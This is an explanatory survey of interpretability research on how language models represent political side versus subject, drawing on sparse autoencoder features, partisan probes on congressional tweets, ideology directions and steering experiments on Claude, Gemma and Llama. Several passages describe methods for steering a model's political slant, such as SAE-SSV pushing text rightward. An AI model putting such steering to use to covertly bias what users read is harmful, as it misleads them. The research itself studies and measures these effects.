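Some political concepts are missing because their features were not published. Anthropic published a selection of its Claude features, and Goodfire filtered its dictionaries before releasing its interface. A gap in Anthropic's lists is therefore much weaker evidence of a missing feature than a gap in Gemma Scope, where anyone can run new text through every feature.

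Even when a release is complete, a search of its labels can miss a feature. GPT-4o mini's Neuronpedia label for feature 13906, in the table of party entries, is "political roles and statements related to elections and legislative processes". Two Gemini models later labelled it as UK parties and as Labour and Conservative MPs. A search for "Labour" would match only the later labels.

The reference corpus can also make features for recent politicians hard to identify. Neuronpedia's pages for Gemma 2 show passages from The Pile, which dates from 2020. Rishi Sunak became British prime minister in October 2022, so the text used to train Gemma Scope could contain many more mentions of him than The Pile does. If the dictionary had a Sunak feature, its page might show only a few early mentions or unrelated passages with weak activations. A labelling model given those passages would probably mislabel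 the feature.

Sources also disagree about which text Gemma Scope was trained on. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) calls The Pile the standard dataset for training sparse autoencoders and cites Gemma Scope as an example. Neuronpedia's page for the layer 3 party feature also lists The Pile as the dictionary's dataset. Lieberum and colleagues, who trained the dictionaries, say they used text from the same distribution as Gemma 1's pretraining data. Their first-hand account is more reliable, so The Pile's cutoff date limits what Neuronpedia's pages show, but not what the dictionary could learn.

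### Why a missing feature does not show missing knowledge

A missing feature doesn't necessarily mean that the model lacks the concept. The London boroughs are the clearest example, because Claude could name boroughs for which the team found no feature. Templeton and colleagues add that the dictionary's reconstruction may still represent a concept that has no dedicated feature, since several related features can specify it together. More information may lie in the activity that the dictionary fails to reconstruct. A dictionary for one layer also can't show what the model computes in later layers.

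Peng and colleagues argue that a reconstruction contains strictly less information about a token than the model's original activity does. They cite a comparison using Gemma 2 9B on 113 classification tasks, such as recognising the names of basketball players. Classifiers that used the dictionary's features didn't outperform those that used the model's activity directly.

When an atlas has no feature for a politician, the simplest way to check whether the model has information about that person is to ask it who they are. To test whether a particular layer holds the information, a researcher can train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on that layer's activity. For example, the researcher could train the probe to distinguish sentences about Modi from similar sentences about other prime ministers. If it succeeded on new sentences that didn't contain his name, the layer would hold information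 about him. A failed probe would be weaker evidence that the model lacks the information, because there might be too few training examples or the information might be in another layer.

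## Do these features mark a political side or only a political subject?

Most of the political entries found in the public atlases seem to mark a subject rather than a side, although a label and a list of promoted tokens are rarely enough to tell. The best evidence for features that mark a side comes from outside those atlases, in a dictionary that the political scientist Wendy Tam trained on tweets by members of the US Congress. Several of its features fire almost only on one party's tweets, but some of these may respond to the subjects that party prefers to discuss.

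### A test with four sentences

Consider the sentences "Congress should pass the ban on assault rifles" and "Congress should reject the ban on assault rifles". A subject feature for gun control fires on both, and a stance feature fires on only one. But a feature for the word "pass" would also fire on only one. Two more sentences, about repealing the ban, separate the three possibilities:

| Sentence | Gun control as a subject | Support for the ban | The word "pass" |
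|---|---|---|---|
| Congress should pass the ban on assault rifles | Fires | Fires | Fires |
| Congress should reject the ban on assault rifles | Fires | Silent | Silent |
| Congress should pass the repeal of the ban on assault rifles | Fires | Silent | Fires |
| Congress should reject the repeal of the ban on assault rifles | Fires | Fires | Silent |

Anyone can test a Gemma Scope feature on such sentences in Neuronpedia. The comparison should use the feature's activation at the last word, because the position isn't clear before then. A feature that passes this test might still mark a view on one policy rather than a political side. To mark a side, it would also have to fire on the same side's positions on other issues, such as taxation and abortion.

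A reader can do a rougher test without running anything, by sorting the texts that most strongly activate a feature by the position each one takes. A one-sided list suggests that the feature marks a political side, but it could also mean that only one side talks about the subject. This is the only test outsiders can do on Anthropic's features with labels such as "support for Donald Trump".

### Talking points in congressional tweets

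Tam's first paper of June 2026, *The Amplifying Mirror*, uses 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between September 2016 and February 2023. When Tam asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a chat-tuned model, to name the author's party from a single tweet, it was right 64.4% of the time. Tam then trained a linear probe on the residual stream at each of the model's 32 layers.

Tam measures success by AUC, the chance that a probe gives a random Republican tweet a higher score than a random Democratic one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14 and changed little after that. At layer 18, where Tam did most of the later work, the AUC was 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests a probe on tweets left out of its training. (The abstract gives 0.945, from a less conservative calculation.) If Tam divided the tweets at random, the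 same member's tweets would have appeared in both the training and the test data, and the probe could have raised its score by learning individual members' habits. Testing the probe only on members left out of its training would rule this out.

A simpler direction, from the average Democratic tweet to the average Republican one, reached only 0.715 at the same layer. Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship has several dimensions, but the gap could also appear if partisanship lies along a single direction. A trained probe can correct for unrelated variation among tweets, such as differences in length or tone, while the difference between two averages does not account for it.

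To see what the probe was picking up, Tam trained dictionaries of 32,768 features on the model's activity over the same tweets, with 64 features active at a time. A classifier that used the layer 18 dictionary's features reached an AUC of 0.911. It therefore put a pair of tweets in the wrong order 8.9% of the time, over a third more often than the probe, which did so 6.5% of the time. The dictionary had kept most, but not all, of the partisan signal. At the final layer, the difference between the classifier and the probe almost disappeared.

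Tam then read the thirty tweets that most strongly activated each of the ten features with the largest weights in that classifier. Five of the features matched recognisable talking points. The companion paper, *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), describes the same five in slightly different words. The table combines the two accounts and adds one of the less readable features.

| Layer 18 feature | What its strongest tweets share | Party of the top 30 |
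|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Attacks on the Biden administration over the tax agency, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy | 30 Republican |
| 19268 | Voting rights, democracy and progressive legislation | 30 Democratic |
| 27699 | Republican opposition to the other party | 30 Republican |
| 27872 | Crime and inflation | 29 Republican |
| 12677 | Social justice, including abortion and guns | 28 Democratic |
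| 7612 | Hostile rhetoric of any kind | 16 from one party, 14 from the other |

Counts such as 30 to 0 are too lopsided to be chance, but they might reflect subject matter. Republicans had good reason to tweet about inflation while a Democrat was president, and Democrats had good reason to tweet about voting rights. A feature that responds only to one of these subjects, whatever the stance, could therefore produce the same lopsided list. This makes the counts for features 19268 and 27872 weak evidence of a stance.

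Feature 12677 is a better candidate for marking a side, because members of both parties tweet about abortion and guns, but 28 of its 30 strongest tweets are Democratic. Feature 9036 is also a better candidate. The tweets cover all four years of Donald Trump's first term, when Democrats often attacked his administration, but none of those attacks are in its top thirty, so it apparently doesn't respond to criticism of governments in general. Running the feature on Democratic tweets that defend funding for the tax agency would show whether it responds to the attack or to the topic.

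Another example from the companion paper shows that party counts can make a stylistic feature look partisan. Of the 20 tweets that activate feature 32143 most strongly, 18 are Republican and 2 are Democratic. They cover Afghanistan, civil rights, fentanyl and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021, but share a format of numbered points, cited sources and formal investigative language. Tam concludes that the feature represents a style that Republicans happened to use more often.

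### Before and after chat training

*The Neutral Mask* compares Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to act as an assistant. People often call this stage RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, but Tam points out that Meta used no reinforcement learning for this model. Meta instead fine-tuned it on example answers, kept the best of several generated answers, and applied direct preference optimization, which adjusts a model towards the preferred answer in each of many pairs.

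The dictionary is almost certainly the layer 18 dictionary from the first paper, because its width, 64 active features, feature numbers and party counts all match. It therefore describes the chat-tuned model's activity on tweets, and Tam applied it to both versions.

Tam gave both versions 84 unfinished sentences, such as "Abortion access in America should be", and scored the layer 18 activity along the probe's partisan direction. Positive scores are on the Republican side.

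| | Base model | Chat-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest and highest score | −0.500 and 1.253 | −0.011 and 0.388 |
| Average score | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Different features active over all 84 prompts | 706 | 244 |
| The five talking-point features | Fired occasionally | Zero on every prompt |

The base model often wrote as a partisan. For example, it completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. The chat-tuned model described the foundation from the outside and listed its positions. Tam interprets this to mean that chat training left the partisan structure in place but compressed the signal and cut its connection to the model's output.

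The measurements don't establish every part of this account. Tam trained the probe only on the chat-tuned model, and therefore cautions against reading the base model's scores as partisan. For the same reason, the claim that the base model's partisan direction remained after training is an inference.

The prompts' format could also explain the narrower range. The chat-tuned model's replies start new sentences instead of finishing the old ones, which suggests that Tam presented the prompts as chat messages. If the measurements came from the last token, it would have been the same formatting marker for all 84 prompts, which could make them look alike regardless of the training's effect. Measuring both versions at the last word of each sentence would remove this problem.

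The chat-tuned model still has the five features that didn't fire on the test prompts. The dictionary learned them from that model's activity, so they do fire on partisan tweets. "Abortion access in America should be" doesn't yet take a side, so a good stance feature shouldn't fire on it. In the base model, feature 12677 fired on six prompts, three about political subjects (abortion, Planned Parenthood and the American Civil Liberties Union) and three about other subjects (a healthy breakfast, retirement savings and buying a car). By this test, the feature is less clearly political than the tweets that activate it most strongly suggest.

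The scores are hard to interpret. Although the chat-tuned model gave balanced answers, its average score of 0.169 is further to the right than the average Republican tweet's score of 0.080. Tam attributes 68% of the model's average to the dictionary's constant bias, which adds 0.114 to every prompt's score, and explains this bias as the average position of congressional tweets. But the average Democratic tweet scored −0.086, so the average across both parties must lie between −0.086 and 0.080, which is below 0.114.

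Tam also steered both versions by adding single feature directions to the layer 18 activity, using 12 prompts and strengths from −6 to 6. The table gives the change in partisan score at the highest strength.

| Direction | Tam's description | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| 9036 | Anti-Biden rhetoric | +1.46 |
| 19268 | Progressive advocacy | −1.28 |
| 32143 | Formal discourse | +0.44 |
| 25717 | Republican style on energy, taxes and spending | +1.29 |
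| 9202 | Democratic institutional voice | −1.16 |
| Full probe direction | Comparison | +12.00 |

These changes are the same for both versions because they follow from the angles between the directions, so only the generated text shows an effect on behaviour. The base model's output described federal diversity programmes as "a joke" when feature 9036 was turned up and as a moral imperative when 19268 was turned up. The chat-tuned model's output described them neutrally both times. The effect in the base model is less clear on abortion, because its answer begins "a right, not a privilege" both with and without steering.

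In *The Amplifying Mirror*, steering the same chat-tuned model along the full probe direction produced partisan text, which counts against Tam's conclusion that chat training severs the path from these directions to the output. Pushed to the left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for universal coverage. Pushed to the right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers" and attributed the words to a Republican congressman, apparently inventing the quotation. The push was 15% to 30% of the size of the model's activity, and the model continued the sentences directly. Tam's experiment may have differed in both strength and format, so the path seems weaker or harder to reach in the chat-tuned model, but not severed.

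Even the full direction didn't always determine which side the model took. In two of the five political examples in the first paper, the answers didn't reverse as expected. The model opposed repealing Obamacare whichever way Tam pushed it, and the leftward push made it argue against adding seats to the Supreme Court, an idea associated with Democrats. Questions about cars and home energy produced similar answers in both directions, but the model recommended moving to cities such as Portland and Seattle when pushed left, and to Oklahoma City and Tulsa when pushed right. The direction seems to combine political positions with the places, people and style associated with each party.

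### Does political slant lie along one direction?

Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, looked for a left-right scale instead of a division between two parties. They used DW-NOMINATE, which scores members of Congress from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their voting records. For each of 552 politicians, they asked three chat models, each with about seven billion parameters, to write a statement in that person's name. They then trained linear probes to predict the politician's score from the output of each attention head, a unit that brings information from earlier tokens to the current one.

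Linear probes on the best heads predicted the order of politicians they hadn't been trained on with a rank correlation of 0.846 to 0.861. More flexible, non-linear probes did about as well (0.838 to 0.872), which supports the idea that the information is linear. Shuffling the scores among the politicians reduced the correlation to about 0.15.

Much of that correlation could come from party alone. If the two parties were equal in size and didn't overlap on the scale, a probe that separated them perfectly but ordered members randomly within each would reach 0.75. To reach 0.854, the best result for Llama 2, a probe would need a correlation of only about 0.42 within each party. The probes therefore capture some differences in conservatism within parties, but less than the overall correlation suggests.

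Two further tests give some evidence that the probes mark a side. Without retraining, the probes predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets with correlations of 0.720 to 0.798, even though outlets have no party membership or voting record. Kim and colleagues also applied a probe token by token while a model wrote essays on immigration and abortion. The score moved towards liberal where an essay gave the case for immigration and towards conservative where it gave the case against, so it changed with the side while the subject stayed the same, much as in the four-sentence test. The team shows this only in selected examples and leaves a systematic evaluation to later work.

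Steering gives some causal support for the view that these directions mark a political side. Across nine policy issues, steering strength correlated with the slant of the resulting text at 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports consistent shifts from a similar method in several languages. Zhang (2026), in *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, extended the approach to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The direction influenced how the models judged bias and rewrote political statements, but it affected simulated votes unevenly. Zhang attributes this unevenness to chat training.

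None of this shows that a model has one ideology direction. Kim and colleagues trained a separate probe for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 and got their strongest predictions by averaging the best 32. Hu, Yang and colleagues argue in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single axis can confuse different political concepts, and they use several dimensions instead. For example, a socially conservative supporter of high taxes has no obvious place on a single axis.

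### Why one scale can need many features

A probe can find a single direction even when no feature in the dictionary represents it. Let **w** be the probe's direction and **x** the model's activity at a token. Since the dictionary rebuilds **x** from its active features, the partisan score splits into parts:

$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} = \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{c} + \sum_i f_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{r}$$

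Here **c** is the dictionary's constant bias, *f* is a feature's value, **d** is its direction and **r** is the part the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Each active feature moves the score a little to the left or right. On an average prompt in Tam's second study, about 34 features moved the chat-tuned model's score to the right by a total of 0.232, and about 30 moved it to the left by 0.191. Four-fifths of the net shift of 0.041 came from the formal-style feature. So a left-right score can be the sum of contributions from many topic and style features, none of which marks a political side.

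A feature's value also can't fall below zero, so a feature that grows stronger as a text becomes more conservative stays at zero for liberal texts. Even a straight scale from liberal to conservative therefore needs at least two features, one for each direction from the centre. A curved scale may need several more.

Bhalla and colleagues included one political concept, political bias, in their study of such curves. They used texts that GPT-5 had adapted to vary continuously in political bias, and a dictionary of 32,768 features for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. Their grouping method recovered political bias as a distinct group of features. This supports the idea of a scale spread over several features, but it doesn't show that each feature in the group marks one side.

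For three other concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature), the team also tried and failed to find the groups by cosine similarity. Features for neighbouring parts of a scale need not point in similar directions. A nearest-neighbour search that starts from a feature for conservatism could therefore miss the features for moderates or liberals.

### Are dictionaries worth using when probes do better?

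The gap between 0.935 and 0.911 in the tweet study fits a wider pattern. Peng and colleagues summarise two large comparisons from 2025 in which sparse autoencoders failed to beat simpler methods. In the comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues on 113 classification tasks, mentioned earlier, autoencoder features gave no advantage even when examples were scarce, unevenly divided between the two answers or partly mislabelled. Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts with Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods, including an ordinary linear classifier and asking a language model, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder did. Prompting and fine-tuning were also better than the autoencoder at making the model write about a chosen concept.

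Tam trained the dictionary on the same tweets that the classifiers had to sort, so the general dictionaries in the public atlases would probably lose more of the partisan signal. A probe is the better choice for a researcher who only wants to know which party a text resembles.

Peng and colleagues reply that these comparisons all begin with a concept the researcher has already named. They argue that dictionaries are most useful for finding concepts nobody thought to look for, such as those that predict partisanship in congressional speeches. A researcher selects the features that predict party, describes each one in words, and then has the speeches labelled by whether they fit the description. This labelling tests the concept without relying on the feature, so a feature that misses half the relevant speeches can still suggest a good hypothesis.

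The tweet studies support this reply. The probe separated the parties more accurately, but no one could tell from its direction alone that the signal included attacks on Biden, voting rights and a formal style of argument. Tam found these by reading tweets but didn't check them across the whole dataset. Labelling all 190,491 tweets for "numbered points and cited sources", for instance, would show whether Republicans use that style more often overall or only in the 20 tweets counted.

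This method finds whatever distinguishes the parties, and that is often a subject. "Tax cuts for the wealthy", one of the concepts in the congressional dictionary that Peng and colleagues cite, could predict a speaker's party because one party raises it more. To separate subject from position, a researcher could label each speech for both, then test whether the feature still predicts the speaker's position among speeches on the same subject.

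## Does turning a political feature up do what its label says?

Reading the texts that activate a feature shows what it responds to, but not how it affects the model's answers. To test that, researchers steer the feature by artificially raising or lowering its activation while the model runs. In October 2024, Anthropic steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet and measured how the model's answers on abortion and immigration changed. Turning up an anti-abortion feature made anti-abortion answers more common, as the label suggests. But it also shifted answers on immigration, by more than five times as much as steering a feature about immigrants did.

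### The October 2024 experiment

Templeton and colleagues had already steered single features for their May paper. Turning up the Golden Gate Bridge feature, for example, made Claude talk about the bridge. They checked these effects on a few samples of text, and Anthropic wanted to know whether systematic tests would also show them.

The intervention adds a constant amount of the feature's direction **d** to the model's activity **x**:

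$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} + s\,\mathbf{d}$$

Here *s* grows with what Anthropic calls the steering factor. A negative factor changes the activity in the opposite direction. Anthropic applied the change to every token, including those in the question, so steering could affect how Claude processed a question as well as how it answered.

The team first looked for strengths that left Claude's general ability intact. It tried nine strengths between −20 and 20 on two standard tests, MMLU (general knowledge) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). Accuracy held up fairly well between −5 and 5 for all 29 features and fell sharply outside that range. Durmus gives an example in the appendix, in which the team turned up the gender bias awareness feature and had Claude complete "I asked the nurse a question, and". At a strength of 5, Claude completed the sentence and added a comment about women in nursing.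 At 12, it did not continue the sentence and talked about schoolteachers instead.

Anthropic's political tests used multiple-choice questions about positions on abortion and immigration, with ten sampled answers per question. The table gives the changes reported for factors between −5 and 5. A dash means the post's text gives no figure.

| Feature | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
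|---|---|---|
| Pro-life, anti-abortion (34M/25929790) | Up 50% | Up 21.6% |
| Left-wing politics (34M/27089503) | Down 47% | From 25% to near 0% |
| Political neutrality (probably 34M/18968591) | From 32% to 50% | Up 24% |
| Immigrants taking jobs (34M/24676708) | – | Changed by 3.9% |
| "Discrimination awareness" (identifier unclear) | – | Down 25% |

The pro-life and left-wing features moved the abortion answers in the directions their labels suggest, and the left-wing feature also had the expected effect on immigration. These changes appear to be measured between factors of −5 and 5, so they combine the effects of suppressing and amplifying a feature. Turning a feature up from its normal level would presumably have a smaller effect.

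The list of 29 also includes a feature for Asian food (34M/8680572), which could have served as a control. If it also moved political answers by several points, small effects such as the 3.9% would mean little. Anthropic doesn't give a figure for it in the text.

### Percentages or percentage points?

Anthropic doesn't always make clear whether a figure is a relative change or a change in percentage points. If anti-abortion answers started at 32%, a relative rise of 50% would take them to 48%, while a rise of 50 percentage points would take them to 82%.

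The left-wing feature's effect on immigration answers must be in percentage points, because the text reports a fall from 25% to near zero and a caption calls this a decrease of 25%. The neutrality feature's rise on abortion is also clearly in points, at 18. The other figures are probably in points too, but this is unclear from the text. According to the same caption, the pro-life feature has the largest impact on immigration answers, but its 21.6% is less than the 24% and 25% reported for other features.

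Anthropic warns that ten samples per question make the results noisy. It doesn't state the number of questions, but all the percentages in Durmus's tables on prompting are multiples of 0.05, which would fit 200 questions with ten answers each. With 2,000 answers, the standard error of a change would be at most about 1.6 points. Sampling noise alone probably wouldn't explain a change of 3.9 points, though the change might not hold for other questions.

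### Did the neutrality feature make Claude more balanced?

Turning up the neutrality feature raised how often Claude chose the anti-abortion answer from 32% to 50%, which Anthropic interprets as neutrality on the issue. But because Claude started below 50%, a push towards the conservative side that stopped at 50% would have produced the same result. So would a push towards answering at random, although Claude's general test scores held up at these strengths.

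The immigration result is harder to interpret because Anthropic doesn't give the starting rate. If it was close to the 25% reported for the left-wing feature, a rise of 24 points would bring it to about 49%, which again looks like balance. But when Anthropic prompted Claude to take a balanced view of immigration, Claude chose the anti-immigration answer only 24.2% of the time. By that standard, the neutrality feature probably pushed Claude past balance and towards restriction. The prompt isn't a perfect standard either, since it described a balanced person as someone who supports regulated legal immigration and border security.

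Testing questions on which Claude normally prefers the conservative answer would help separate the explanations, because a feature for balance should make that answer less common and a push to the right should make it more common. The ten samples per question could also show whether Claude wavered on each question or took firm positions that happened to divide evenly. Neither check would show what Claude does when it can give both sides. Tam argues that forced-choice questions rule out balanced answers, so the slant in the answers may partly come from the format.

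### Why the label and the effect differ

Anthropic's explanation is that it chose and labelled the features by the contexts in which they fire, not by the behaviour they cause. The encoder weights determine when a feature fires, but steering adds the feature's decoder direction, and the effect of that depends on how later layers respond. Steering also adds this direction in contexts where the feature would normally be inactive. The pro-life feature does not appear to fire on text about immigration, so amplifying it during an immigration question puts Claude in a state it would rarely reach by itself.

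The gender bias awareness feature has a misleading label. Turning the feature up from −5 to 5 raised Claude's gender bias score on BBQ, a test of social stereotypes, by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. Anthropic suggests that Claude may have overemphasised gender in its answers. The two features for impartiality and multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine of the test's categories, so some labels were a reasonable guide.

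The immigration feature's narrow label makes its weak effect less surprising. If the feature represents the topic of immigrants taking jobs, rather than agreement that they do, turning it up could make Claude mention jobs without making it favour immigration restrictions.

The pro-life feature may affect Claude's answers on immigration because Claude learned from text by people whose views on abortion often predict their views on immigration. Amplifying the feature could make Claude answer as a typical pro-life writer would, on other issues as well as abortion. If so, the side effect comes from what Claude has learned about people, and a better dictionary would not necessarily remove it.

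### Prompts had side effects too

Durmus's results for ordinary prompts give this explanation some support. For each issue, Anthropic wrote five prompts that told Claude what to believe, then asked it the same kinds of questions without steering any feature. Two of the appendix's tables seem to have swapped captions, so the figures below follow the column headings.

| View given in the prompt | Anti-abortion answers | Anti-immigration answers |
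|---|---|---|
| Strongly for abortion rights | 13.05% | 40.85% |
| Generally for abortion rights | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Mixed feelings about abortion | 46.5% | 34.2% |
| Generally against abortion | 83.0% | 51.45% |
| Strongly against abortion | 68.05% | 48.45% |
| Strongly for immigration | 38.7% | 6.4% |
| Generally for immigration | 29.6% | 4.3% |
| Balanced view of immigration | 50.65% | 24.2% |
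| Cautious about immigration | 51.85% | 51.9% |
| Strongly against immigration | 51.0% | 55.2% |

Switching from the prompt generally for abortion rights to the one generally against abortion raised anti-abortion answers by 70 points and anti-immigration answers by 35. The side effect was half the size of the main effect, compared with a little over two-fifths for the pro-life feature, if both of that feature's figures are in points. Anthropic describes prompting as comparable to steering in both its intended and unintended effects, but stresses that its experiments were limited. On immigration itself, though, the prompts moved answers by up to 51 points, compared with 3.9 for the immigration feature.

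Some side effects don't fit the idea of a typical speaker. The prompt strongly in favour of abortion rights led to anti-immigration answers 40.85% of the time, far more often than the milder version did. Claude also chose fewer anti-abortion answers when told to oppose abortion strongly than when told to oppose it generally. Anthropic doesn't explain either result.

Studies of other models also suggest that political issues are connected internally. Hu and colleagues trained separate directions for different political concepts in a Llama 3 8B model. At layer 8, the direction for economic equality, a left-wing concept, had a correlation of 0.85 with the direction for authority, a right-wing one. At layer 28, the correlation was −0.17. The same push could therefore have different side effects at different layers, and some might not match the way people's opinions go together.

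*Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models* (2025) describes two groups of neurons, one for a general political stance and one for positions on particular topics. Together they make up about 5% of the model. Freezing the general group while training a model on one issue reduced the spillover to other issues. If Claude's pro-life direction also affects a general stance, it would change the immigration answers. This evidence is indirect because the study concerns neurons and further training rather than features and steering.

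Anthropic lists other limits. It tested 29 features out of millions, on multiple-choice questions that capture only a narrow part of the model's behaviour. All the features came from one dictionary, and a larger one might have narrower features with fewer side effects. Adding a constant can create internal states that are extreme or "ungrammatical" for the model. Anthropic suggests rescaling only the features that are already active, or changing one feature only when another is active. It concludes that steering may not yet be a reliable way to make targeted changes.

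### Choosing features by what they change

If a label based on top activations doesn't predict a feature's effect, researchers can measure the effect first. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) give each feature two scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are also among its 20 most promoted tokens. The output score is how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of its promoted tokens. The comparison of Gemma and Llama also used the output score.

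They scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using Gemma Scope's 16K dictionaries. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both. A layer 8 feature for the word "primary" (index 9508) had an input score of 0.82 and almost no output score. Turning it up strongly made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". A layer 22 feature for hair (index 8827) had an output score of 0.81, and turning it up by a suitable amount made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

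Arad and colleagues then tested steering on the chat-tuned 9B model with a standard set of 500 concepts. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. They describe the gain as two- to threefold, but that compares their results with lower scores published by another team. Prompting the model instead of steering it scored about 1.07 at both layers. The test pairs each concept with a feature, so removing weak features apparently also removed their concepts from the average. A researcher can use the filter to learn that a pro-life feature is unlikely to steer well, but not to find a better one.

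A more basic limitation of the output score is that it doesn't measure political position. The score is higher when a feature makes its own promoted tokens more likely, so an abortion feature could score high by making the model write "abortion" more often, whichever side the text took. Identifying a stance feature would also require measuring the position of the resulting text.

*When Models Refuse*, the retitled June 2026 revision of Kabir's (2025) study comparing Gemma and Llama, reports output scores for features selected on political questions. At least three-quarters of the scores were below 0.01 in both models, and the median for Gemma was zero. By comparison, only about 60% of Arad and colleagues' random features fell below their cutoff of 0.01. These results show that a difference in firing between liberal and conservative answers is a poor reason to expect a feature to steer the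 model. Political features may not be unusually weak, though, because the ones tested came from near the middle of each model, where output scores tend to be low anyway.

In May 2026, Anthropic tested how well the usual descriptions of features predict the effects of steering. Its researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when turned down. Claude Opus 4.7 then ranked the features in each group by how likely they were to have this effect. On a scale where 0 is perfect and random ordering averages 0.5, it scored 0.457 with the top activations alone and 0.446 with the top activations and promoted tokens. With the top activations and the later features that each candidate influences, it scored 0.381. With all three, it scored 0.355.

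The groups were few and deliberately difficult, and Anthropic presents the work as preliminary. In one example, among several similar features related to desperation, the one that changed Claude Haiku 4.5's behaviour was connected to later features for acting on desperation, while the others were connected to features for discussing it. This is close to the difference between a stance and a subject, and two features that both look "pro-life" on their pages might differ in the same way.

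### Steering with public political features

Researchers have used features from the public atlases to steer open models politically, but usually several at a time. Kabir tested two steering methods. One of them, Steering Target Atoms, selects features from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope by how often and how strongly they fire on the desired answers. With both methods, Gemma's answers shifted, while Llama mostly refused.

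*SAE-SSV* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which is by a different team from Llama Scope, used labelled examples to choose the features. The researchers took matched pairs of left- and right-leaning statements and found the 128 features that best separated the two sides. They then trained 50 classifiers on these features, kept the dimensions with the most weight and adjusted a combined direction to make text more right-leaning without damaging its fluency. GPT-4o mini judged whether each steered text had the intended slant.

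| Base model | Combined features | Best of four other steering methods |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60.5% | 45.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 61.3% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55.0% | 39.3% |

The method did better than the alternatives in every model, but it still failed on at least about two in five texts. The results table has no figure for unsteered text, some of which GPT-4o mini might also have judged right-leaning. The team steered only from left to right. They used base models, which may be easier to steer than chat-tuned ones. In Tam's experiments, single partisan features changed the base Llama's text but not the chat-tuned version's.

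A group of features may work better than a single one partly because of feature splitting. If a wide dictionary has divided opposition to immigration among several features, turning up only the one about jobs would leave out most of the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that choosing the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best way to steer. It recommends also including features that point in nearly the same direction as a probe for the desired behaviour, since these tend to be about equally effective. But a direction made by combining and reweighting dozens of features has no entry in any atlas, and its effect can't be inferred from the labels of those features.
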